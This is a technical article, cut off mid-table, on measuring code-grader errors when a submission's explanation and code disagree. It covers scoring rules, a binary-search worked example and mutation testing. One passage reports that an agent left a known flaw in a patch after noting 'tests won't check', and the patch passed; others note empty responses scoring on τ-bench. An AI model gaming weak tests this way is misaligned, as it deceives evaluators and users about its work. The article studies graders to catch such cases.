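# Testing code graders with explanations and implementations that disagree

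## What a code grader does and how its mistakes are counted

A coding benchmark is a set of programming problems with a fixed procedure for marking the answers. A language model, or an agent built on one, answers the problems, and a grader accepts or rejects each answer. The benchmark score is the share of answers accepted. On many benchmarks, an answer, also called a submission, consists of a written explanation of how to solve the problem and a program that should carry out that solution.

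The score therefore depends on the grader as well as on the model. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses separate symbols for the share of responses that are correct (θ) and the share that the grader calls correct (p̂). If a grader accepts everything, p̂ = 1 whatever θ is. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports a milder case from practice, in which an agent that returns only empty responses succeeds on 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. Some of those tasks are deliberately impossible, and the grader counts doing nothing as the correct response to them.

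Wrongly rejected answers are harder to notice than wrongly accepted ones, because a rejection looks just like a failure of the model. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) introduces software-revival tasks for coding agents and includes an audit of its own graders. The researchers found 28 defects, of which 24 caused correct work to lose credit and 2 let incorrect work pass. In all but one case, they had first blamed the model.

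### Test suites, judges and combinations

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a grader as any logic that scores some aspect of an agent's performance. People can also grade, but they are slow and expensive, so benchmarks mostly use them to check the automatic graders.

The traditional automatic grader for code is a test suite. It runs the program on chosen inputs, compares the results with the expected ones, and accepts the program only if every test passes. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of issues from Python projects on GitHub, a patch has to make the failing tests pass without breaking the tests that passed before. This method is cheap, fast and repeatable. However, *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) points out that a fixed set of tests covers only a small part of the possible inputs, so a wrong program can pass. A suite can also fail a correct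 program. Anthropic describes tasks that ask for a script without giving a file path, while the tests look for the script at one particular path. A test suite runs only the code, so the explanation doesn't affect the grade.

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to give the verdict. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CodeJudgeBench*, write the verdict as the output of LLM(p ⊕ r ⊕ q), where p is the programming task, r the response, q the instruction to act as a judge, and ⊕ the formatting that joins the three into one prompt. A judge can compare two responses or give a verdict on a single submission. It usually doesn't run the code, so it can misread it. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), misunderstood code statements account for 19% of the cases in which judges called correct code wrong. More elaborate judges are themselves agents,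 an option that *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) places at the far end of the design space. When a submission consists of an explanation and code, the judge receives both in the same prompt. The instructions can specify how much weight to give each, but the judge may not follow them.

Many evaluations combine tests with LLM graders. According to Anthropic, coding evaluations typically use unit tests for correctness and an LLM with a written rubric for overall quality, and the designer either requires every grader to pass or sets a threshold on a weighted sum. *AgentLens* (2026) pairs test runs and other formal checks, all of which must pass, with an LLM review of the agent's whole working record. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) reports that a simple aggregate of generated tests and rubrics can work better than either alone. If every component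 must accept, a single component can stop a wrong submission, but it can also stop a correct one by mistake.

### Two mistakes, two rates

Counting a grader's mistakes requires a set of submissions with labels, that is, with the verdict each one deserves, established independently of the grader. Suppose there are 200 of them, 120 deserving acceptance and 80 deserving rejection, and the grader produces these invented counts:

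| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deserves acceptance | 108 | 12 (false rejections) | 120 |
| Deserves rejection | 24 (false acceptances) | 56 | 80 |
| Total | 132 | 68 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of submissions deserving acceptance that the grader accepts, here 108/120 = 0.90. Specificity is the share of submissions deserving rejection that it rejects, here 56/80 = 0.70. Both are estimates with a margin of error, because they come from a finite set of cases. The grader accepts 132 of the 200 submissions, so the benchmark score would be 66%, although only 60% deserve acceptance. The score is off by only six percentage points despite 36 mistakes, because the 12 false rejections lower it and the 24 false acceptances raise it. A roughly correct score is therefore weak evidence that the grader is good.

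Neither rate means much alone, because a grader that rejects everything has a specificity of 1 and one that accepts everything has a sensitivity of 1. Youden's index, J = sensitivity + specificity − 1, gives both of them 0, a perfect grader 1, and the grader in the table 0.60. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same quantity, in percentage points, as its main measure of checking programs written by language models. On tasks where the checker inspects the state an agent leaves behind, the checkers written by GPT-5.6-sol accepted 0.0% of the deliberate attacks but only 23.0% of the valid solutions, so the first figure alone would make them look better than they are.

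Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is a poor substitute because it depends on the mix of correct and incorrect submissions. If 80% of submissions are incorrect, a grader that rejects everything has 80% accuracy.

The literature has no settled names for the two mistakes. Research on graders usually treats a correct solution as the "positive" outcome, so a false positive is wrong code that the grader accepted. Lee and colleagues and Yin and colleagues use the term this way, as does *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), where the false-positive rate is the fraction of incorrect solutions that pass all tests. But people who write tests to find bugs tend to call the bug the positive. In *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026), a true positive is an alarm raised by a real bug, and a false positive is an alarm raised when there is no bug. A false positive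 in that paper is therefore a false rejection, while in the others it is a false acceptance. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoid this ambiguity in *Beyond Output Correctness*, which examines graders of reasoning about code. They count 709 "missed errors", where faulty reasoning got a high score, and 360 "false alarms", where correct reasoning got a low one. The terms "false acceptance" and "false rejection" are just as clear. Readers comparing a rate across papers should also check which submissions are in the denominator.

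### One problem, four submissions

A small problem is enough to show what happens when the two parts of a submission come apart. Given a list sorted in ascending order and a value x, return the first position whose element is at least x, counting positions from 0, or the length of the list if there is none. The standard solution is binary search, which keeps a range of possible answers and halves it at each step:

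```
lo, hi = 0, len(a)
while lo < hi:
    mid = (lo + hi) // 2
    if a[mid] < x:
        lo = mid + 1
    else:
        hi = mid
return lo
```

This correct program, C, moves right, past the middle element, only when that element is smaller than x. The wrong program, C′, differs only in its comparison, `a[mid] <= x`, so it also moves right when the middle element equals x, discarding a position that might be the answer.

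For the list [1, 3, 3, 5] and x = 3, both programs first check position 2, which holds a 3. C keeps that position as a candidate and searches to the left, finds another 3 at position 1, then a 1 at position 0, and returns 1. C′ searches to the right, finds the 5 at position 3, and returns 3. If x is not in the list, the two comparisons give the same result for every element, so the programs behave identically. For x = 4, for example, both return 3. A test suite that searched only for absent values would therefore accept both programs.

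Explanation E describes C: if the middle element is less than x, the search continues to its right; otherwise, the search keeps that element as a candidate and continues to its left. Explanation E′ describes C′, with "less than or equal to x" in place of "less than x". E is sound and E′ is faulty, though they differ by only a few words, and the programs differ by a single character. Pairing each explanation with each program gives four submissions.

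| | Code C (correct) | Code C′ (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| **Explanation E (sound)** | E+C: both right | E+C′: sound explanation, wrong code |
| **Explanation E′ (faulty)** | E′+C: faulty explanation, right code | E′+C′: both wrong, yet in agreement |

E+C′ and E′+C are the mismatched cases. The correct verdict for each submission depends on the benchmark's scoring rule, particularly on whether the explanation counts. An explanation and its code can agree and both be wrong, as in E′+C′, where the code does exactly what the explanation describes. *ReCode* (2025), a method for training code models with rewards for their reasoning, also separates agreement from correctness. Its checking prompt has one criterion for whether the reasoning is sound and another for whether the code faithfully implements it.

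### What ordinary submissions leave open

Imagine five graders, each following a simple rule without error, and give them all four submissions.

| The grader accepts when | E+C | E′+C′ | E+C′ | E′+C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the code is correct | accept | reject | reject | accept |
| the explanation is sound | accept | reject | accept | reject |
| both are right | accept | reject | reject | reject |
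| at least one is right | accept | reject | accept | accept |
| the two agree | accept | accept | reject | reject |

The first four graders give identical verdicts on E+C and E′+C′, so no number of submissions like these could distinguish a grader that checks the code from one that ignores it. On the two mismatched cases, the same four graders give four different pairs of verdicts. The fifth grader is a reason to keep the matched submissions in the set as well. On mismatched cases it gives the same verdicts as a grader that requires both parts to be correct, and the two differ only on E′+C′.

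This would matter less if real submissions were often mismatched. The best count comes from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are They All Good?*. They took 1,023 pairs of reasoning and code that three reasoning models of late 2024 and early 2025 had produced for two benchmarks, CoderEval and a part of SWE-bench, and compared the annotators' judgement of the reasoning with the test results for the code. Adding up their results by model gives:

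| | Code passes the tests | Code fails the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning correct | 185 | 56 |
| Reasoning incorrect | 25 | 757 |

In 942 of the 1,023 pairs, or 92%, the reasoning and the code are either both right or both wrong. A grader that judged the reasoning perfectly but never received the code would therefore agree with most of the test results. Its sensitivity would be 185/210, or 88%, and its specificity 757/813, or 93%, for a J of 0.81. It would give a benchmark score of 23.6%, when 20.5% of the programs pass. Anyone checking it on these submissions would conclude that it was a decent grader of code. On a set of only mismatched pairs, labeled only by whether the code is correct, it would get every verdict wrong.

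The 92% is probably too high. The annotators could see the error messages when they judged the reasoning behind failed programs, which may have made them more likely to find fault with it. For one model on CoderEval, the two judgements coincide in all 230 pairs, which is suspicious. Still, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) found a similar link in *Coding Triangle*. They had models write both explanations and programs for 200 competition problems, and the models that were good at coding tended to be good at explaining too. Explanation scores were typically 0 to 20% higher than code scores, so a sound explanation with failing code is likely the more common mismatch, as it is in the table above.

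The 81 mismatches that occur naturally in this data are hard to use as a test because they also differ from the other submissions in other ways. Of the 56 pairs with correct reasoning and failing code, 44 come from SWE-bench, which supplied only a third of all pairs. Of the 25 pairs with incorrect reasoning and passing code, 18 come from a single model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. If a grader did badly on these mismatches, the cause might be the harder benchmark or that model's way of writing.

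Removing the text from ordinary submissions also doesn't show whether a judge uses the text to understand the code or simply trusts it. Jiang and colleagues asked twelve LLM judges to pick the correct program from a pair, where guessing gives 50%. The judges averaged 71.4% with the full responses, 70.3% with only the code and its comments, and 69.3% with the comments removed too. The text helped a little, but it would also help a judge that simply trusted it, as long as the better text usually came with the better code.

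Built cases avoid the difficulty because they change one part and hold the other fixed. E+C and E+C′ differ by only one character of code, so a grader that ignores the code cannot tell them apart. E+C′ and E′+C′ have the same code, so a grader that accepts the first more often than the second is responding to the explanation. Real judges are less consistent than the five imaginary graders, so in practice we compare acceptance rates over many such sets of four. It also helps to submit C′ with no explanation, because a judge that still accepts it has misread the code rather than been misled by the text.

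*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports an experiment of this last kind, though with multimodal judges rather than judges of code. Fourteen judges evaluated the same wrong answers with and without a plausible explanation, and rejected those answers about 13 percentage points less often when the explanation was included. With the explanation, judges accepted more than a third of the answers they had called definitely incorrect without it. The figure was 10% when the explanation offered no support for the answer, so most of the effect came from the explanation's content rather than the added text alone.

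## Which verdict is right when explanation and code disagree

Before counting a grader's mistakes on E+C′ and E′+C, someone has to decide the correct verdict for each. That verdict depends on the benchmark's scoring rule, which states which submissions should be accepted. For example, E′+C contains a program that works and an explanation that would lead a reader to write one that doesn't. Accepting it is correct on some benchmarks and a mistake on others.

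### Three scoring rules

The simplest rule considers only the code. A submission deserves acceptance if its program solves the problem, whatever the explanation says. Another rule requires both parts: the program must solve the problem, and the explanation must describe a correct way to solve it. A benchmark can also give separate marks, one for the explanation and one for the code, with no overall verdict. The four binary-search submissions then get these labels:

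| Scoring rule | E+C | E′+C′ | E+C′ | E′+C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | accept | reject | reject | accept |
| Both parts required | accept | reject | reject | reject |
| Separate marks: explanation | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Separate marks: code | pass | fail | fail | pass |

Cases like E+C′ should be rejected under both of the rules that give a single verdict, but the correct label for E′+C depends on the rule. Suppose a grader accepts 90 out of 100 E′+C cases. If only the code counts, these are 90 correct acceptances, and the grader's sensitivity on these cases is 0.90. If both parts count, they are 90 false acceptances, and its specificity on these cases is 0.10. Readers therefore need to know the rule to interpret an error rate on such cases.

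Separate marks avoid this choice, but they require two labels for each case and produce two sets of error rates. They also show when the explanation has wrongly affected the code mark, which a single verdict hides. This has happened if a grader passes the code in E+C but fails the same code in E′+C.

*Idea First, Code Later* (Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues, 2026) argues for marking explanation and code separately in competitive programming, where contestants have to find an algorithm and then write a program that runs within set time and memory limits. Most evaluations score only the program, and a failed program doesn't show which step went wrong. Coding Triangle (Zhang and colleagues) also marks the two separately, and adds a third mark for how well the model writes test cases. Other methods combine the two, such as ReCode, which rewards reasoning only when the code passes.

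### Why agreement is not enough

A grader that checks only whether the code does what the explanation describes needs no reference solution, and it flags both mismatched cases. But it accepts E′+C′, where the code follows the explanation's faulty method. If only the code counts, it also wrongly rejects E′+C, whose program works.

The damage depends on how many submissions are wrong in both parts. Of the 1,023 pairs of reasoning and code in the previous section, 92% were either right in both parts or wrong in both. If the two parts agreed in all of these pairs, the grader would accept them all, although only 18% of submissions should pass under a rule that requires both parts to be right. The actual acceptance rate would be lower than 92%, because an explanation and a program can be wrong in different ways.

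Agreement between the explanation and the code is still useful when combined with a check of the code. If the program is correct and does what the explanation describes, then the explanation describes a correct method. But the two can both be correct and still disagree, because they can use different methods.

### How often explanation and code part in real output

The choice of rule matters more when models often produce mismatched submissions. Hadhoud and colleagues had models write an explanation and then a program with that explanation in the prompt, so each program is paired with a specific explanation. An experienced competitive programmer judged 22 of the explanations, written by GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 for the 11 problems of one university contest. The official tests decided whether the programs passed.

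| | Program passes | Program fails |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation sound | 12 | 3 |
| Explanation faulty | 0 | 7 |

Three of the 22 submissions are mismatched, and all three pair a sound explanation with a failing program. Two of these programs were too slow and one crashed. None of the seven faulty explanations came with a passing program, but seven is too few to rule out that kind of mismatch. Even if 40% of programs with faulty explanations passed in general, a sample of seven could plausibly contain none that did. Hadhoud and colleagues used an LLM judge to assess the explanations of all 19 models in the study, and a few programs passed even though the judge had called the algorithm wrong. However, the judge had disagreed with the expert on 4 of the 22 explanations, so its mistakes could explain these cases.

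In the same study, the 19 models solved an average of 37.7% of 83 problems when given the official explanations, up from 23.2% with no explanation. More than 60% of the attempts therefore failed even though the model had been given a correct algorithm. GPT-5, the best of the 19, solved 83.1%. Newer models would probably do better, but these results suggest that wrong code accompanying a sound explanation is a realistic concern.

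In Coding Triangle, the gap between explanation and code scores was widest on problems of medium difficulty. Zhang and colleagues used separate prompts for the explanation and the program, so this gap isn't a mismatch rate. Even if each pair had come from a single response, the average scores wouldn't show how many pairs were mismatched. If e is the share of sound explanations, c the share of correct programs, and b the share of submissions with both parts right, then the share of mismatched submissions is e + c − 2b. With e = 0.6 and c = 0.5, b can be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, so the mismatch rate could be anywhere from 10% to 90%. A benchmark that gives separate marks should therefore publish both marks for each submission, as well as the averages.

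*An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (Xue, Uddin and Wang, 2025) uses the term "claim-implementation mismatch" for cases where a model announces one approach in its reasoning and then implements another. Twenty-one participants assessed the reasoning of six models on 100 Python tasks and found problems of logical consistency in 7.5% of tasks. That figure also includes gaps in the argument and steps in the wrong order, so mismatches alone must be rarer. But the participants checked whether each step of the reasoning followed from the previous one, not whether the finished program matched the reasoning, so they would have missed any disagreement that arose only in the code. The published example of a mismatch is also doubtful, because the plan is faulty whether or not the code carries it out. The task is to mark shared values on a plot whose vertical axis shows the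 values, which requires horizontal lines, but the model proposes vertical ones in its reasoning.

*Décalage* (Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning with code directly. Four small models, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, wrote C++ functions from software requirements, each after three to six steps of reasoning. One prompt asked for C++ code, and the other for secure, defensive code. The researchers searched the reasoning for words that refer to a check, such as "validate" or "verify", and the code for patterns that perform one, such as a test for an empty value.

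With the secure prompt, the reasoning for 1,372 functions mentioned a check, but the search found no check in 50.1% of them. With the general prompt, it found none in 66.5% of 966 such functions. For example, the reasoning for one function meant to validate HTML describes parsing the page and scanning it for harmful content, but the code consists of comments and `return true`. The reverse mismatch also occurred. With the secure prompt, 16.7% of the functions whose reasoning mentioned no check contained one.

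These percentages are rough because nobody compared the search with human judgments. The search counts the word "ensure" as announcing a check, although the researchers dropped it from another list for being too generic. This probably makes disagreement look more common than it is. But the search also accepts any check in the code, even if the reasoning described a different one, which makes disagreement look rarer. A missing check doesn't prove that the code is wrong, since the requirement may not need it, so the study measures agreement and is only weak evidence about correctness.

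*From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied larger models on harder work. The researchers ran agents based on four open-weight models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software projects, and extracted 76,537 checkable claims from the agents' reasoning. Another agent checked each claim against the original code and the relevant documentation, and refuted 11.2% of them. After checking a sample by hand, the researchers estimated that at least 9.6% of the claims were faulty. Claims that a proposed fix would work, which most resemble the explanation in a submission, were faulty more often (14.7%) than claims about what the task required (5.5%).

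Of the 188 attempts that failed the tests, 127 had at least one defect that the researchers could trace to a faulty claim. They found no such link for the other 61, and in some of these, correct reasoning came with faulty code. In one attempt, DeepSeek-V3.2 correctly listed a function among those to move to a new module. It deleted the function from the old module and changed the import, but never added the function to the new module.

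Faulty claims were almost as common in successful attempts, appearing in 205 of the 212 that passed the tests. If a single false claim makes an explanation faulty, 97% of the successful attempts are mismatched. But most faulty claims did no visible harm, either because the agent later corrected them or because they concerned code that the patch didn't depend on. Even in the failed attempts, only about one in 26 faulty claims was directly linked to a defect. The claims also come from working notes, which contain false starts that an explanation written for a reader would normally leave out. The mismatch rate in this data depends almost entirely on how serious an error must be for the explanation to count as faulty.

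### The case for rejecting correct code with a faulty explanation

The code-only rule and the rule that requires both parts disagree only about cases like E′+C. The argument for rejecting these cases has four premises:

1. A benchmark score should show how well a model can solve problems of a certain kind, and not only that it produced these particular programs.
2. A correct program is incomplete evidence of this ability, because the model may have been lucky or may have recalled a published solution.
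3. The explanation supplies some of the missing evidence, since a model that describes a method that doesn't work has probably not understood the problem.
4. People rely on explanations when they review, change or learn from code, so a faulty explanation does harm even when the program is correct.

The obvious objection to the premise about ability is that someone who only needs working code will run the program and never read the explanation. If a benchmark is meant to predict how often a model's code will work, rejecting E′+C makes the score less accurate, because this program works. The objection is decisive for such a benchmark, but it has little force for one meant to help a school choose a programming tutor.

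Explanations are a weak remedy for luck and recall, though both are real problems. A lucky guess may pass the tests for one problem, but a model is unlikely to guess its way through hundreds. A model can recall solutions across a whole benchmark, but it can recall explanations as easily as programs. AtCoder, the contest site that supplied the problems for Coding Triangle, publishes both. Choosing problems that the model is unlikely to have seen helps more, and Hadhoud and colleagues took theirs from contests that the major public platforms don't host.

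The premise about understanding assumes that the explanation reflects how the model arrived at the program. A model may write the explanation afterwards, or write it first and then not use it. Mahmud and colleagues make a similar point about their own data, where the reasoning is text the model wrote before the code, not a record of how it produced the code.

Wang and colleagues provide the best evidence that stated reasoning shapes the code. They replayed failed attempts up to the moment before submission, then sent the agent a message correcting one faulty claim that they had linked to a defect. The agent fixed the defect in 162 of 182 replays, and the revised patches typically differed from the originals by only about 13 lines. The researchers conclude that the faulty claims had caused the defects, but stating the right fact could help an agent even if the false claim had not guided its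 work. A message that only asked the agent to check its patch again would have been a useful comparison.

Even the stronger reading doesn't help much with E′+C. The program there uses "less than" where the explanation has "less than or equal to", so the explained method can't have produced the program. The more clearly the two parts disagree, the less we can learn from the explanation about where the code came from.

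The premise about readers holds up better. A programmer who trusts E′ might change the working comparison in C to `<=` and introduce a bug. The usual objection is that explanations are informal and loose wording is not an error. "Continue to the right of the middle" is a good description for most readers, even though it doesn't specify what happens to the middle element. If every inaccurate statement counted as a fault, the rule would reject nearly all the successful attempts that Wang and colleagues studied.

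Setting a threshold for what counts as a fault answers most of this objection. An explanation is faulty if a competent programmer who followed it would write a program that fails on some valid input. E′ is faulty by this standard because following it leads to C′. A slip that any competent reader would notice and correct is not a fault, and neither is a false remark about something the solution never uses.

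With this threshold, the argument is a good reason to require both parts when people will read the explanations and the model is told that they count. It doesn't show that every grader should reject E′+C. The code-only rule is better if a benchmark's tasks never call for an explanation or its users only run the code. Separate marks for explanation and code suit a benchmark with both kinds of user.

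### Hard cases

The rules are easy to apply to the binary-search example, where each part is clearly right or wrong. Real submissions are often less tidy.

| Submission | Code only | Both parts required | Separate marks (explanation / code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound plan, but the program fails because an import is missing | reject | reject | pass / fail |
| Flawed plan and wrong program, but weak tests pass | reject | reject | fail / fail |
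| Sound explanation of one algorithm, correct code for another | accept | accept | pass / pass |
| Sound explanation and correct program with one false comment | accept | depends on the comment | depends / pass |

A program with a missing import doesn't run, and none of the three rules has an exception for small errors, so the submission is rejected. This may seem harsh when one more line would fix it. Separate marks are the most informative here because they show that the model had found the right method. The label also depends on what the task asks for. Mahmud and colleagues told their models not to write `#include` lines, the C++ equivalent of imports, so a model that left them out was following instructions.

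Time limits create a similar difficulty. In the contest that the expert examined, several of DeepSeek-R1's programs were too slow. One had an efficient plan but wasted time converting numbers to text, while another followed a plan that was itself too slow. The expert called the first explanation correct and the second incorrect, because the rubric requires an algorithm to stay within the stated limits. For the search problem, an explanation that says to scan the list from the left would be correct as the problem stands, but incorrect if the problem set a time limit that only binary search could meet.

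A wrong program that passes weak tests is still wrong. A researcher who labeled the binary-search cases using only tests that search for absent values would record E′+C′ as a faulty explanation with correct code, and might then blame a judge for rightly rejecting the program. Wang and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash left a flaw in its patch after writing "tests won't check" in its reasoning, and the patch passed. Passing code with a flawed plan can also be E′+C, where the program departs from the plan and happens to be right. Distinguishing the two requires looking for an input on which the program fails.

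Suppose the explanation describes a scan from the left and the program performs a binary search. Both methods are correct, so the submission should pass under all three rules, although it would fail a check for agreement. The explanation could still mislead a reader about the program's running time. To prevent this, a benchmark has to require agreement as well as correctness.

A grader can make a related mistake by comparing the explanation with a single official solution. In the expert's sample, 4 of the 15 sound explanations used a different approach from the official one. The rubric of Hadhoud and colleagues explicitly counts such explanations as correct, but a grader that required the official approach would have failed all four.

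If only the code counts, a false comment doesn't matter, because it doesn't change what the program does. If the explanation counts as well, the benchmark has to state whether comments are part of it. If they are, the same threshold applies to them. The comment "the list has at least one element" would be false in program C, because the problem allows an empty list, but a programmer who believed it could still write a correct search. The comment "Stop as soon as x is found" is more serious, because following it for the list [1, 3, 3, 5] and x = 3 gives position 2 instead of 1.

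Omissions are probably the most common difficulty. Xue and colleagues found incomplete reasoning in 44.5% of tasks, and it most often left out the handling of unusual inputs. Explanation E doesn't mention the empty list, but the omission is harmless because a programmer who follows the explanation will write a program that handles one correctly. In one of the Python tasks, by contrast, the program had to double numbers wherever they appeared, including inside longer text, but the model's reasoning covered only text that was entirely a number. This explanation is faulty, even though every step in it may be correct, because anyone following it would write a program that fails on valid inputs.

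## Building cases with a sound explanation and wrong code

Cases like E+C′ deserve rejection under either single-verdict rule. They are also fairly easy to label, because one input that the program answers wrongly proves that the program is wrong.

### The procedure

1. Start from a submission with a sound explanation and a correct program, such as E+C.
2. Copy the explanation word for word.
3. Change the code in one place, and nothing else.
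4. Find a valid input on which the changed program gives a wrong answer. Store the input, the answer that the problem requires and the answer that the program gives. If no such input turns up, discard the case.
5. Keep the original submission as the matched control, and have the grader judge both versions separately.

In the search problem, the change replaces `<` with `<=`. The stored proof is the list [1, 3, 3, 5] with x = 3, for which the problem requires 1 and C′ returns 3. Anyone can check the label by running C′ once on this input.

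The starting program needs checking too, even if it comes from the benchmark. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* used CoderEval, which has 230 problems each in Java and Python. The reference solutions for 20 of the Java problems and 39 of the Python problems failed the benchmark's own tests. For another 26 Java problems, an empty function or one that only returned a fixed value passed the tests. The next section covers how to show that a program is right, which takes more work than showing that one is wrong.

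### Mutation testing and its two assumptions

Software testers have checked test suites this way since the 1970s and call it mutation testing. They make a small change to a program, producing a "mutant", and run the suite on it. If a test fails, the suite has "killed" the mutant. The share of mutants killed is the suite's mutation score, and each survivor points to something the suite doesn't check. For example, a suite that searches only for absent values lets C′ survive. When a grader is tested the same way, the share of mutants it rejects is its specificity on those cases.

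The method suits E+C′ particularly well. According to *Mutation Analysis with Execution Taints* (2024), it assumes that errors arise when programmers turn their mental model into code, so the idea is right but the code is wrong.

Mutation testing rests on two assumptions. The competent programmer hypothesis holds that programmers write code that is correct or nearly correct, so small changes resemble real mistakes. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues apply it to a competent programmer who understands the task well in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*. The coupling effect holds that tests that catch small faults will also catch most larger ones. Without it, a high mutation score would mean little. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) argues that mutants are worth catching only if they are coupled to real faults.

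The coupling effect has good support for test suites, but the evidence on the other assumption is mixed. *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis* (Stein, Herbold and colleagues, 2021) cites one early study in which about 20% of bugs were simple and another in which about 85% were. For real bugs from five Java projects, the researchers searched for a chain of standard mutations that would turn the corrected code back into the faulty code. The eleven default operators of a popular tool fully reproduced only 14 bugs, and adding five more raised this to 27. The most common obstacle was that real bugs often involve a different method call or a whole conditional block, which simple operators cannot insert. In all the chains found with the larger set of operators, changes to the boundary of a comparison, like the one in C′, appeared only seven times, while removed method calls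 appeared 1,603 times.

Stein and colleagues still consider the hypothesis true. They estimate that ten or fewer mutations would reproduce 60% of the bugs they had reproduced at least in part. But ten changes is a generous reading of "nearly correct", and a test set of only single-character edits would not resemble these bugs.

It is also unclear whether the coupling effect applies to LLM judges. A test catches a fault by running the program, and a large fault usually changes the output on many of the inputs that would reveal a small one. A judge that only reads the code may flag a suspicious `<=` and miss an unimplemented requirement. Each judge therefore has to be tested to see whether its success on small faults carries over to large ones.

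### Three sources of wrong code

| Source | Realism | Subtlety | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based changes | low: one small edit of a fixed type | mixed, with many obvious faults | very cheap to produce |
| Faults written by a language model | higher, if the model has real bugs as examples | the model can aim at gaps in known tests | model calls, plus checks for traces of rewriting |
| Real rejected submissions | highest | whatever occurs, often several faults at once | someone must judge the explanation and repair the code |

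Rule-based tools apply a fixed list of edits, such as swapping a comparison or changing a constant. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026) ran one such tool on the 164 small Python problems of HumanEval and obtained 2,841 changed programs. More than a third didn't run properly or timed out, and about half failed the few tests that come with the benchmark. Only 126, or 4.4%, passed those tests and then failed a much larger set. This yield is poor for finding gaps in the original tests, but it is less of a problem for testing a judge, since more than half of the programs ran and failed at least one test, which proves they are wrong.

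The same study tried "test-aware" generation, in which a language model received the problem, the correct solution and the original tests, and had to write a subtle bug that would pass them all. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 144 of the 164 HumanEval problems, compared with 20 when it didn't see the tests. On MBPP, a similar benchmark, it succeeded on 299 of 378 problems with the tests and 87 without. Allowing up to two more attempts, with feedback on what went wrong, raised the HumanEval figure from 144 to 161. With a smaller model, GPT 5.1 Codex Mini, each verified HumanEval fault took 36.6 seconds, compared with 54.0 seconds for the rule-based tool, though this leaves out the price of the model calls.

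These faults are useful for testing LLM judges, but they would not give a fair evaluation of the original test suite. The procedure keeps only programs that pass that suite, so the suite's specificity on them is zero by construction. This figure doesn't measure how many ordinary wrong submissions the suite would accept.

A language model can also produce faults that depend on what the code means. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes SMART, a system that searches 130,000 real bug fixes for code similar to the target and shows the model the closest matches as examples. In one case, the model replaced a call that counts rows with one that counts columns. In an evaluation on 1,991 real Java bugs, the tests that expose the real bug also caught the generated faults in 92.6% of cases, compared with 57.9% and 32.0% for two earlier methods based on language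 models. SMART's faults still resembled the real bugs only loosely, averaging 0.38 on a scale where 1 means that a generated fault and the real bug fail exactly the same tests.

There is no need to argue that real rejected submissions are realistic. They also contain faults that mutation tools rarely produce, such as the slow programs in the expert's sample from Hadhoud and colleagues. However, it is hard to find enough of them, because someone has to confirm that each explanation is sound. They also come without a matched control. A researcher can make one by repairing the program with the smallest possible change and leaving the explanation alone, provided that the repaired program is correct. If the original program has several faults, though, the repair may be so large that the two versions differ in much more than correctness.

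Pairing a sound explanation from one submission with a rejected program from another saves effort, but the two may use different methods, and a grader could then reject the case for that reason alone.

### Changes that leave the program correct

Some code changes don't affect what a program does. If `lo` never moves past `hi`, replacing `while lo < hi` with `while lo != hi` changes neither when the loop stops nor what the program returns. Testers call the changed program an equivalent mutant. If the test set labels it "wrong", a grader's correct decision to accept it will be counted as a false acceptance.

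No procedure can decide for every program whether a change is equivalent. Kiele and colleagues cite a range of 5–20% for the share of mutants that are equivalent, while Wang and colleagues treat the share as negligible in their work on SMART. A small share may matter little to someone improving a test suite, but it matters more when measuring a good grader. If a grader rejects 95% of wrong programs and accepts all correct ones, its measured specificity falls from 0.95 to about 0.86 when 10% of the supposedly wrong programs are actually correct.

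Requiring a failing input removes this problem, because an equivalent mutant doesn't have one, but it also discards some real faults. On the two benchmarks, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 65 programs that passed both the original and the extended tests, and one of the researchers examined all of them by hand. Only 9 were equivalent. Another 49 had genuine faults that the extended tests had missed, and the remaining 7 depended on a gap in the problem statement. Discarding all 65 would have removed mostly real, very subtle faults, which are the most useful for testing a strong grader. It is worth constructing inputs specifically for the changed line before discarding a case.

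The input also has to be valid, and the problem statement has to determine the correct answer. Three of the nine equivalent programs misbehaved only on inputs outside the specification. One of the ambiguous problems is to write a function that merges three dictionaries, but the statement doesn't specify which value to keep when they share a key. A changed program that keeps a different value from the original isn't wrong, even though comparing their outputs would suggest it is.

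Speed can also complicate the label. If `mid = (lo + hi) // 2` in C is changed to `mid = lo`, the program still returns the right answer for every list, but it checks the elements one by one from the left. If a time limit makes the slower search a fault, the stored proof has to include the running time.

### How subtle is the fault?

A grader that catches only glaring errors will score well on a test set full of them. The set should therefore record how subtle each fault is. A simple measure is the share of random valid inputs on which the changed program fails.

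The table gives this share for four changes to C. Each list contains ten whole numbers, drawn at random and then sorted, and x comes from the same range.

| Change to C | Fails when | Range 1–1,000 | Range 1–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `lo = mid` in place of `lo = mid + 1` | some element is smaller than x (it never stops) | 91% | 85% |
| `hi = len(a) - 1` at the start | every element is smaller than x | 9% | 5% |
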